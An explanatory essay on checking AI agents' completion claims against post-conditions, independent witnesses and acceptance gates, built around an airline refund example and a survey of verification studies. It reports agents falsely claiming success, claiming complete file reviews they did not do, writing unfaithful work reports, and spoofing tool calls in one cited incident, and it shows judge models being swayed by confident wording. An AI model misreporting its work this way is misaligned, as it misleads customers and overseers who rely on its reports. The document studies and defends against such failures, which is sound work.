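# Checking AI-generated claims with witnesses and post-conditions before accepting them

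## What it means to check an AI's claim before accepting it

When an AI agent reports that it has finished a task, checking the claim means using evidence from outside the agent's own account to decide whether to believe it, before anyone relies on it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives a simple example. An airline's AI customer-service agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of the refund. Nothing crashed and no error message appeared, so the customer leaves believing the matter is closed, and probably nobody at the airline notices until the customer complains that the money never came.

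Advani calls this false success, which is a report of completion when the required state does not hold. How often it happens varies greatly with the setting. Catching it first requires deciding what "processed" should mean.

### Three things "done" can mean

An agent that reports a refund as done could be relying on any of these facts:

- The agent issued a call, meaning that it sent the refund service a request naming the reservation, the amount and the card.
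- The service accepted the call and replied without an error.
- The required state came about: the refund now exists in the airline's system, for the right amount and to the right card.

Each of these can happen without the one below it. Deal Engine's *Refund lifecycle & statuses*, the documentation of a commercial refund service for airlines, makes the difference explicit. A successful reply to the service's refund call reads "Queued for processing", which the documentation explains as "accepted and queued, not done". The service then carries out the refund in the airline's own reservation system, which can take about two minutes, and records a final value of REFUNDED or ERROR, neither of which a client can set. A refund that was safe to submit can still fail at this stage if the airline's system is down or the ticket has changed since the quote. An agent that reads "Queued for processing"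 and tells the customer that the refund has gone through has mistaken an accepted request for a completed refund.

In Advani's case the database has no record of a refund. The agent may never have issued the call, or the service may have rejected it, but the customer is told the same thing either way. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a work on overseeing long agent runs, lists distinctions of this kind that a judge of evidence must make: planned versus executed, attempted versus succeeded, read versus modified, and claimed versus actual verification. The last one matters because an agent can also falsely report that it checked the database afterwards and found the refund.

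An action can also succeed without a reply that confirms it. In *ADF-EA*, a system for agents that operate physical devices, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that a device may acknowledge a command and do nothing, and that a command may time out after the action has succeeded. An airline agent that gets no reply and sends the refund again may pay the customer twice.

Even REFUNDED may not mean what the customer has in mind. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline. Under the airline's policy, the money for a cancelled flight reaches the original payment method in 5 to 7 business days. If a customer takes "processed" to mean "on my card", the evidence is in the bank's records, not the airline's database. So somebody has to choose which fact the word stands for before the work starts. Otherwise it is easy to choose whatever the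 agent happened to achieve.

### The parts of a check

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat an agent as a language model together with the control loop that runs it, the interface through which it acts, the way the system represents its state, and the permissions it holds. They distinguish the model; the harness, which is the software that manages the model's context, tools and retries; the environment; and the delegator, the user or institution that grants the authority to act. In the refund example, the environment contains the reservation database and the payment service, and the delegator is the airline. The model generates the sentence that the customer reads, but the state of the environment determines whether it is true. Zhu and Cai therefore call success "verifiable" only when evidence outside the model's own narrative can confirm it.

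A claim is a statement by an AI system that something is true or that the system has made something happen. An effect is a change in the world outside the AI system, such as a new row in a refunds table. "I have refunded you" is a claim about an effect, while "8,633 equals 89 times 97" is a claim of fact that involves no effect, and the two need different kinds of evidence.

The checker is the program that tests a claim, a state or a piece of evidence against a stated condition. The adjudicator weighs the evidence and issues the verdict, and it may be a program, a model or a person. For a simple refund, one short program can do both jobs by querying the table and issuing a verdict based on the result. Weighing the evidence becomes a separate job when sources conflict, for example when the airline's table shows a refund but the card processor's log does not. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a system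 for checking long agent tasks, the adjudicator is a fresh run of the same model. It reads the records of two earlier investigations and can uphold their findings, overturn them or leave them unresolved.

The acceptance gate is the point where the system accepts a claim, sends it back or leaves it undecided, before anyone relies on it. At the airline, it would sit between the agent's draft message and the customer. It would have held the message about the refund while the query ran, and because the query returned no results, the customer would not have received the message.

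### Writing the condition down

The standard notation for such conditions is older than AI agents by half a century. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced what programmers now call the Hoare triple. He wrote it P {Q} R; the usual modern form is

{P} C {Q}

where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the post-condition. In words: if P is true before C starts, then Q will be true when C completes. Hoare added the proviso that the program must actually terminate. One of his examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r, and its post-condition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. The condition is silent about how the program gets there. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero for ever, and the triple still counts as true, because there is no completion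 at which to test it.

For the refund, C is everything the agent does between the customer's request and its report. With illustrative field names, the two conditions might read:

```
P   reservations["R1"].user_id           = "U1"
    reservations["R1"].payment.method_id = "card_1"
    reservations["R1"].payment.amount    ≥ 686.00
    refunds has no row with reservation_id = "R1"

Q   refunds has exactly one row with reservation_id = "R1",
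    and in that row
        amount    = 686.00
        currency  = "USD"
        method_id = "card_1"
        status    = "REFUNDED"
```

Each part of Q rules out a particular failure. "Exactly one" catches a double payment after a timeout, the status field catches a refund that is still in the queue, and the method field catches money sent to the wrong card. In Advani's case, Q fails because there is no row, and the checker can establish this without reading the conversation.

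P matters too. If a human colleague had refunded the ticket the day before, Q would be true even if the agent did nothing, because Q describes a state regardless of who produced it. Testing P at the start shows that the row appeared during the agent's run, which is better evidence that the agent caused it, though another process could still have written the row in the meantime. Neither condition covers whether the customer was entitled to a refund or whether the agent damaged another reservation along the way.

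Hoare reasoned from the text of a program, so a triple he proved held for every run. Nobody can currently derive in this way what a language model will do over a long conversation. A gate on an agent's work therefore checks Q on the state left by one run, and a pass does not guarantee that the next run will also pass.

### Two senses of "witness"

People who write about verification use the word "witness" in two ways, and the difference matters for what a gate can ask for.

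In complexity theory, a witness, or certificate, is data supplied with a claim that lets a checker confirm it without redoing the work. A claim x is true exactly when there is a witness y for which R(x, y) holds, where R is a fixed test. To be useful in practice, y must be short and R must run quickly. For example, a checker could confirm that 8,633 is not prime by trying the primes in order, but it would not find a divisor until the 24th. Given the witness (89, 97), it needs only one multiplication. The gap becomes enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long, because multiplying stays quick and no known method for ordinary computers finds the factors efficiently in general. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the witness, because no y passes the test if the claim is false.

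In the other sense, which is closer to the legal one, an independent witness is an observation or record of an effect from a source that the claiming agent does not write or control. Its worth depends on where it came from. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents, lets a cited record count as a witness to an agent's behaviour only if its type of evidence can prove behaviour, its type of source is allowed to serve as a witness, and the two types are compatible. The result of a tool call must also be paired with the call itself. Of 110 combinations of evidence type and source type, 11 qualify without the paired call and 3 more qualify with it.

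The factorisation is easier to check with a certificate, and the refund with an independent witness. An independent witness for the factorisation would be a second program, from another supplier, that factors 8,633 by itself and gets the same answer, but it would add almost nothing to the multiplication. For the refund, the obvious independent witness is an entry in the card processor's ledger, which the airline reads through its own connection. The nearest thing to a certificate for the refund is probably a receipt with the processor's digital signature, which the agent hands over with its report. A checker can confirm the signature by arithmetic, but this establishes only that the holder of the processor's key signed the receipt. To believe that the refund exists, the checker must still trust the processor. A certificate can establish a mathematical fact on its own, but accepting a claim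 about an effect seems always to require trusting some party that observed or recorded it.

### How a gate can go wrong

A gate that must answer yes or no has two ways of being right and two of being wrong.

| | Gate admits the claim | Gate refuses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| Claim is false | false acceptance | correct refusal |

A gate is sound if it never admits a false claim, and complete if it admits every true one. Real gates achieve neither perfectly, so it is more useful to measure two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the gate admits, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it refuses. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, the first by refusing every claim and the second by admitting every claim.

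The share of admitted claims that are false, which is presumably what the airline cares about most, depends on how many of the incoming claims are false as well as on the two error rates. In an invented example, a gate with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 2% checks 1,000 refund claims. If 100 of the claims are false, the gate admits 882 true claims and 5 false ones, so about 0.6% of the admitted claims are false. If 500 are false, it admits 490 true claims and 25 false ones, and the share rises to about 5%. The two errors also have different consequences, since a false acceptance leaves the customer without the money, while a false rejection makes the agent repeat work it has already done, which can also cause a double refund.

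Sometimes the evidence can neither establish nor refute the claim, for example because the database query times out, the checker lacks permission to read the table, or the refund is still in the queue. A gate then needs an undecided verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a design for verification by a separate agent, calls a check "unavailable" if the environment offers no way to carry it out, and "failed" if the check or its review did not complete. In Deal Engine's test environment, for example, checking for REFUNDED is unavailable because no refund there ever reaches that value, so a checker that waited for it would wait indefinitely.

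A failed probe must not count as a pass, because a timeout looks the same whether or not the refund exists. If a probe fails with probability f, regardless of whether the claim is true, and the gate otherwise admits a share a of false claims, then counting failures as passes gives a false acceptance rate of f + (1 − f) × a. With f at 5% and a at 1%, the rate rises from 1% to about 6%. The actual rate is probably higher, because an outage that stops the checker from reading the database may also have stopped the refund service from writing to it, in which case probes fail most often when claims are false. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* records any crash, timeout or malformed output as "failed". *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a stricter policy, under which the verifier rejects a claim if it cannot retrieve the cited source and returns the reason to the investigating agent.

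A failed probe also should not count as proof that the refund is missing. Li and colleagues treat an absent effect and insufficient evidence as different conditions with different remedies. Good evidence that the effect is absent can justify a retry, while missing evidence calls for another observation or for stopping. The airline should therefore check again before retrying the refund. Because a gate can avoid errors by leaving every claim undecided, anyone who quotes its two error rates also needs to give the share of claims it leaves undecided.

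### Five views on what should justify acceptance

People who build and study these systems disagree about which evidence should open the gate, and their positions fall roughly into five views:

- The agent's report is enough, or at most a reader needs the transcript, the recorded messages, tool calls and tool results of the run.
- The resulting state must satisfy a post-condition, a view that *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers for agent tasks, builds into its instructions: where state evidence can witness a requirement, "the state comparison must be the gate".
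- The claimant must supply a certificate that a small checker can confirm, as certifying algorithms do with every answer they return.
- Records settle a claim provided that the right party wrote them, which is the thought behind the witness rule in *EIO-Agents*.
- A second agent should investigate the claim, gather its own evidence and decide, as in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, where separate roles propose, run and review each check.

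## The view that the agent's report or transcript is enough

The case for relying on text is largely practical. A reader who judges a run from the agent's report, or from the transcript behind it, needs no access to the airline's database and no post-condition written in advance. The same instructions work for a refund, a code review or a literature search, and even for tasks where nobody knows how to write a post-condition. The reader can be another language model, which needs only one call, and the run can be judged months later, when the environment no longer exists.

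A transcript is also more than the agent's own account, because it includes tool results, which normally come from outside the agent. If an agent claims it ran the tests but the complete transcript contains no test command, a reader can tell that the claim is false without inspecting the code. The transcript is often the best available evidence of what the agent did.

### Choosing between runs by reading them

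*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes an ambitious case for judging by text. Models often solve a task in at least one of several attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, at least one run on the leaderboard succeeded for 98.9% of the tasks. The remaining problem is picking the right run. An ordinary judge model reads a transcript and writes down a score, say from 1 to 5, but it often gives a good run and a bad one the same score. On Terminal-Bench, 27% of comparisons ended in such ties.

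Their remedy uses information that an ordinary judge throws away. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. The ordinary judge keeps only the most probable one, while Kwok and colleagues average over all of them. If the model gives 60% to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4, the run gets 4.6, and a run with a 90:10 split gets 4.9, where an ordinary judge would give both a 5. The full score is

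```
R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g  p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)
```

where x is the task, τ the transcript, p the probability that the model gives to score level v_g, and φ(v_g) that level's numerical value. The sums run over G score levels (20 in the main experiments), K repeated readings and C criteria. For coding tasks there are three criteria: whether the run meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

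To rank many runs of one task, they rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and convert each pair of scores into a probability that run i is better than run j, 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j))). Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, so they first arrange the runs in a random ring and compare only neighbours. Each run appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any position bias in the model. They then take the k best runs as "pivots" and compare every other run only with those. With 20 runs and 3 pivots, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

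With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader, the method scored a successful run above a failed one in about 77 to 78% of pairs. On Terminal-Bench V2, using the method to choose among five GPT-5.5 runs per task raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so reading the transcripts achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

That is useful, but choosing a run is easier than deciding whether to accept one. On the remaining 7.9% of tasks, all five runs had failed, and the tournament still returned a winner. One of the paper's examples shows the difference. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other never checked equivalence on the supplied database, and failed. Over 100 readings, an ordinary five-point judge preferred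 the correct run 12 times, tied 88 times and never preferred the wrong one. The averaged 20-point score preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. If somebody has to pick a run, 77 is much better than 12. But an acceptance gate can return an undecided verdict, so for a gate the 88 ties were probably the better result. Averaging more readings reduces random variation but not any consistent bias.

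### How often a confident closing message is false

Advani measured how often false success occurs and tested whether a reader can detect it. The data are 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. The benchmark's program compares each run's final state with the task specification. By this comparison, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

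Advani then sorted the failures by their closing message, using two lists of text patterns. The first list has completion language such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and the second has admissions and hand-offs such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the first list, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither. There were 616 false successes (36% of the failures and 6.2% of all runs), 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the pattern-based labels 91.5% of the time.

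The label applies to the whole run, so an agent that cancelled the right flight, refunded the wrong amount and closed with "your reservation has been cancelled" would count as a false success, even though that sentence is true. The figure of 616 is therefore not a count of invented actions. This way of counting still seems reasonable, because the customer would leave with the wrong idea of what happened.

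GPT-5.2 ended 13% of its failures in a false success, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, did so in 79%, the highest rate of the eight models. In its false successes, the written reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check that it had. By domain, false successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in airline and retail but only 3% (15 runs) in telecom, where the simulated user can check the state independently, much as a real customer can see whether the phone has a signal. Advani suggests only as a hypothesis that a second observer makes false successes less common, because tau2-bench has one such domain and it differs from the other two in other ways.

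The rate of false success was much higher in a second data set, from the personal-app benchmark AppWorld. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a status. These agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder, all much older models, so the percentage is probably a poor guide to current agents. The result does show that false success is not an artifact of the pattern lists, because the label here comes from a database field rather than from anyone's wording.

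### Judges and word counts

Advani gave 295 of the tau2-bench runs to five judge models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For each run, the judge read the transcript and assessed whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The judges had no tools, so they could not query the database. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* proposes a different kind of judge, which can run its own checks.

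The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed.

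Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. They rated failures with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" than failures with honest ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640. Stronger evidence comes from the condition in which the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. Comparing that list with the recorded calls should be nearly mechanical, but Sonnet still scored only 0.632. The weakness therefore lay at least partly in the judges rather than the text. The five models tested all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

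A far simpler method did better on the same benchmark. Advani trained a classifier to separate false successes from true ones using the frequencies of words and word pairs, with rare ones given more weight. When it flags the 10% of runs it ranks as most suspicious, it catches 72% of the false successes, and 50% of the flagged runs are false successes. When it flags 5% of runs, it catches 51% of the false successes, and 72% of the flagged runs are false successes.

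Suppose an airline has 1,000 runs that were either true or false successes, and about 70 are false, the same rate as in Advani's data. The classifier flags 100 runs, of which 50 are false successes and 50 are reviewed needlessly. Among the 900 runs it lets through, 20 are false, or 2.2%, compared with 7% with no check. That is a useful reduction for about a millisecond of computing per run, but the classifier still misses more than a quarter of the false successes.

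Two of the headline figures need some care:

- Advani reports that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge at the same flag rate. The published rates suggest that the two faced different mixtures. The judge's figures fit a test set in which almost half of the runs were false successes, and there even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could catch only about 21% of them. A fairer comparison is that the classifier flags about 5% of the correct runs to catch 72% of the false ones, while the judge flags about 8% of the correct runs to catch 13%. The classifier still wins easily.
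- The classifier's AUROC is 0.94 when training and test runs share tasks and 0.83 when they don't. A recall of 72% looks high for the lower value, so it may belong to the easier test.

Advani calls the classifier a triage signal that should not run without human review. Its vocabulary is specific to a domain, so its AUROC falls to about 0.67 when it is trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A linear version recovers to between 0.79 and 0.83 after 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. The classifier and the judges also changed their verdicts in 20 to 25% of cases when GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style and left the actions as they were. When the stakes are high, Advani recommends comparing the claim with the environment directly.

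### Checking what an agent says it did

Reading the agent's report or transcript should work best for checking claims about the agent's own activity, since the transcript records that activity. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such claims with five file-review tasks: planning a software team's sprint, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. Every task fitted in every model's context window, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room. Twelve models each did every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

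A program decided which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as touched if a single line found nowhere else in the material appeared in a tool result, which is a lenient test. Even so, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the computed list of files and sorted these 774 incomplete runs:

- In 409 (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
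- In 213 (27.5%), it left the gap unmentioned.
- In 152 (19.6%), it admitted that the review was partial.

Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent claimed it was complete or didn't mention the gap. By this definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents made them cover more files, but 83 to 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

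Each task contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a partial review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was partial.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, partly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The method is more applicable to ordinary work than the rates are. A short program that reads the transcript can refute "I reviewed every file" with near certainty, without a judge having to assess the run. It is much weaker at confirming the claim, because in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

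The results from real development work are less extreme. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers first gathered cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories.

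| Category | Claims | What the agent got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | completeness (110), behaviour under a promised condition (71), an intermediate result offered as proof that the whole works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | the outcome of a check (21), what it had done (13), a quantity (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | a cause it had not established (25), a technical rule (17) |
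| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | the object (13), the version (12), the source (3) |

Some claims fall into more than one category, and the shares cover problems that a user noticed. Most of these agents had done real work. One merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but the pull request tracked a different branch. Another reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

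To estimate how common this is, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 work reports against the preceding records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The sample comes from public repositories whose developers chose to share their logs, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. The 37.24% and Advani's 6.2% also measure different things, because a report can contain a wrong claim even when the task succeeded.

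They also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than Advani's judges. It splits a report into checkable claims and compares each with the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.06% when averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims.

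This is good evidence that a strong model can check a report against a transcript, and it weakens the case for generalizing Advani's result on judges. But the annotators based their labels on the same records that FaithDetector reads, and the scoring left out claims that could not be settled from those records. The 93% therefore measures agreement between report and transcript. If a tool's reply was misleading, both the annotators and the detector could have accepted it.

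### When success and failure read the same

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes misleading replies of this kind. Many command-line programs stop to ask a question, such as whether to delete a file. If the harness has closed the program's input, the program gets no answer, uses its default and may exit with status 0, the conventional code for success. In a test of 156 such commands, 18 (11.5%) returned status 0 without performing the requested action. For example, the deletion command `rm -i` left the files in place.

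The researchers gave five models 15 tasks, with three attempts at each, in which the agent had to answer a question of this kind before the required action would go through. A program that the agents never saw checked the final state and found 34 false successes among the 225 runs. The researchers then trained a classifier of Advani's type on the transcripts and tested it on tasks it had not seen. When set to flag 10% of runs, it caught 6 of the 34 false successes, while flagging runs at random would have caught three or four.

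The fall from 72% to 18% probably has several causes. The agents ran on older open models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), and the classifier had far fewer runs to learn from. But there is also direct evidence that the transcripts lacked information. False successes fell to 9 when the harness detected a waiting program, interrupted it and told the agent what the program was waiting for, but 20 remained when the harness detected and interrupted the program without explaining. The models were the same in both cases, so most of that difference must come from what the agents could read.

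Deal Engine's refund service shows the limit of relying on a transcript. When the agent reads "Queued for processing", the transcript of a refund that will go through can be identical to the transcript of one that will end in ERROR, so no reader can tell them apart, however capable the model and however many times it reads them. The agent could wait and query the final status, and the transcript would then contain good evidence. But that evidence would come from the query, and the reader would be relying on the harness to have recorded the reply faithfully, which is not always safe. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

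The report and transcript are still useful for choosing what to check first. A program can reject a claim that the transcript contradicts, and a classifier or a judge can send the most suspicious runs to a person or to a check that takes more work. A claim about an effect is less likely to be false if the run raises no flag, but nobody has yet observed the effect.

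## The view that the resulting state must be checked against a post-condition

People who hold this view do not let an agent certify its own work. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) make it a principle that the agent carrying out a task must never declare it complete. This guards against mistaking a successful reply for a finished job, which Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, describes as the assumption that "execution equals success".

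Proponents of this view want to check the state itself, because two runs with the same transcript can leave the database in different states. But someone has to specify in advance what the database should contain, and this requirement causes most of the view's difficulties.

### Contracts and endpoints

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) turned Hoare's conditions, a tool for proving things about programs, into a contract between a routine and its caller. Meyer compares it to hiring a courier in Paris. The client provides a package of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. The contract guarantees the client a minimum result and protects the courier from being held to anything more. In Eiffel, the programming language built on this idea, a routine lists its preconditions under `require` and its post-conditions under `ensure`. A failed precondition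 means the bug is in the caller, and a failed post-condition means it is in the routine. A routine with no `ensure` clause has the post-condition True, which every state satisfies. Likewise, if nobody has written a post-condition for an agent's task, no final state can count as a failure.

Meyer wanted fewer checks than were usual at the time. He argued that each condition should be one party's responsibility, because redundant tests add code that can itself go wrong. He treated testing the conditions at run time as optional. That makes sense when the supplier is a routine that a programmer can read and correct, but for agents the test has to run every time.

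In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark use a file transfer between two computers to argue that the test belongs at the end, on the stored result. A disk can misread the file, the software can garble it while copying, the network can lose part of it, and either computer can crash. The receiving computer therefore reads the finished file back from its disk and computes a checksum, a short number derived from the contents, which is compared with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. Safeguards at the earlier stages can make retries rarer, but they can't replace this check, because even a perfect network wouldn't help if the receiving disk stored the file wrongly.

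For a refund, the stages are the agent's tool call, the refund service and the airline's reservation system, and the endpoint is the record of the completed refund. The analogy is weakest on retries, because paying a customer twice does harm, unlike sending a file twice.

### Checking a refund step by step

Suppose customer U1 writes: "Please refund reservation R1 to the card I paid with." The same customer holds a second reservation, R2, for a flight next month. With invented values, the check would go like this:

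1. Derive the condition from the request before the agent starts. The airline's system must end up with one completed refund for the reservation, for the full refundable amount, to the original payment method.
2. Bind the identifiers and expected values. The request contains neither an amount nor a card number, so a program looks up R1 and fills in 686.00, USD and card_1.
3. Capture the prior state. The program records that R1 has no refund, that R2 is confirmed with seat 14C, and that U1 has one older refund for another trip.
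4. When the agent reports success, read the state back through a separate path. The checker queries the reservation database with its own read-only login and ignores both the agent's message and the refund service's reply.
5. Compare what it finds with the required values.
6. Issue a verdict: admit, refuse or undecided.
7. If the verdict is not "admit", retry or escalate.

The comparison might look like this:

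| Field | Before the run | Required afterwards | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds for R1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Amount | none | 686.00 USD | 686.00 USD |
| Payment method | none | card_1 | card_1 |
| Refund status | none | REFUNDED | REFUNDED |
| Status of R2 | confirmed | confirmed | cancelled |
| Seat on R2 | 14C | 14C | none |
| U1's other refunds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The refund is correct, but the agent has also cancelled R2, perhaps because it thought the request covered both trips. The gate rejects the claim and returns the two rows that failed.

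At this point the agent must not run the whole task again, because it might issue a second refund. Li and colleagues' ADF-EA rejects a repeated request to set a state if the effects of the first request still hold and no attempt is pending. The agent may therefore repair R2 but not reissue the refund. ADF-EA also allows a claim of completion only when current evidence covers every goal and nothing remains unresolved, so an agent cannot report success just because it has given up. If another passenger has taken seat 14C in the meantime, no retry can restore the earlier state and the case should go to a person.

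Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If the checker takes its expected values from the agent, an agent that misreads the fare as 586.00 will refund 586.00 and pass the check.

There is some evidence that the harness can't replace Step 4 by just instructing the agent to look before it reports. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examines 21 false reports of completion from runs without a gate. In six of them, the agent had read the target, found nothing there and reported completion anyway. In four, it had read a nonzero total for the parent directory and mistaken it for the target file. Only one of the 21 reports came with no read-back. Most of these agents could have found out the truth, but they read the wrong thing or ignored what they read. If the condition is fixed in advance, the agent no longer decides what to read or whether to heed the result.

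The checker must also be read-only, so that it can safely repeat its reads. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a checker can query the state once or keep polling until it settles. An incomplete checker may mistake partial success for complete success, while an overly strict one may wrongly trigger a retry when an update is slow to appear. Requests with several parts need a verdict on each part. *TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework for agents, blocks the final answer until it has verified or waived every mandatory obligation.

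### Where the conditions come from

An airline can write one template for refunds and let a program fill in the values, but it would need another template for every other kind of request. Park argues that nobody can fully specify an agent's task at design time, because requests such as "prepare for a business trip" are too vague. He proposes completing the specification just before the run, using company policies, manuals and past records. He applies this method to business travel and managing industrial equipment, but only in conceptual case studies, so the method's error rate is unknown.

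Most work on tool contracts assumes that the contracts already exist. *Contract2Tool* (2026) studies whether a program can learn a tool's preconditions and effects from observable evidence. It borrows its representation from automated planning, where the STRIPS system described each action by what it requires and what it changes. A learned contract could help establish whether the refund tool had its usual effect, but not whether the customer wanted this refund. Any condition, however it was written, can be met even when the result isn't what the customer meant.

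### What has to stay the same

The rows for R2 are in the table because an agent can reach the target and do damage elsewhere. Yang and colleagues, in *Task-State Governance*, write the complete condition as

```
Valid  ⟺  (S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)
```

where S_desired contains the target values that the user has authorized, S_preserve the facts that must not change, and S_observed what the applications currently show. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Their example is a project briefing that has to move by one day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team must change, but a flight that the user has already booked must not. In their tests, an agent that planned its steps in advance sometimes altered neighbouring form fields when it revised the plan. A check on the target alone would not have caught this.

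The second half of the condition, what the agent must leave alone, is harder to write because people rarely mention it. Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule entitles a client who meets a contract's stated obligations to the result. But he lets general rules, such as the law, apply to every contract without being repeated in each one. An airline could likewise state once that no refund task may change any reservation except the one named, and that no refund may exceed the original payment.

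A stricter check would compare the entire database before and after the run and refuse any change outside a permitted list. This would also catch damage nobody anticipated. It should work well in a test environment, where only the agent writes to the database. In a live airline system, thousands of unrelated changes may arrive during the run, and the checker can't separate them from the agent's changes unless the database records who made each one. Checking only a list of protected facts avoids this problem but misses damage to anything else. TaskVM, the prototype that Yang and colleagues built for *Task-State Governance*, uses such a list, and its guarantee covers only the specified facts that are visible on screen.

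### When the condition already held

If an airline employee refunded R1 this morning, an agent that does nothing this afternoon will still pass any check that looks only at the refund's final state. Yang and colleagues call this the no-op loophole. TaskVM's verifier closes it by requiring visible evidence that the agent made the change.

Meyer's notation offers a more exact way to write this. One of his examples is a routine that adds a child to a node in a tree, with the post-condition

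```
child_count = old child_count + 1
```

where `old` refers to the value when the routine started. A routine that does nothing fails this condition whatever the count was before. The version for refunds would be that the number of refunds for R1 has gone up by one.

That condition alone would be dangerous, though, because if the colleague's refund is already there, the agent can satisfy the condition only by paying the customer again. A before-and-after condition suits requests to add something, such as a $50 voucher that the customer should get even if they already have one. For a request to bring about a state, it seems better to check whether that state already holds before the agent starts, as the third step above makes possible. If the refund already exists, the agent shouldn't run, and the customer can truthfully be told that the refund exists but not that the agent issued it.

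To show that the agent itself made the change, the harness can attach an identifier to the agent's request, if the service stores that identifier with the refund. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, uses identifiers in the Praxa system so that a service can recognize a repeated request. A checker could look for the same identifier in the refund row.

### What the checker actually reads

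Systems built on post-conditions read quite different things. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a Hoare contract to every tool. Their system keeps a store of trusted facts, S, and lets the model call only tools whose preconditions hold in S. After each call, it tests the tool's reply, r, against the post-condition Q:

```
accept = 1  if (S, r) ⊨ Q and r is well formed
         0  otherwise
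```

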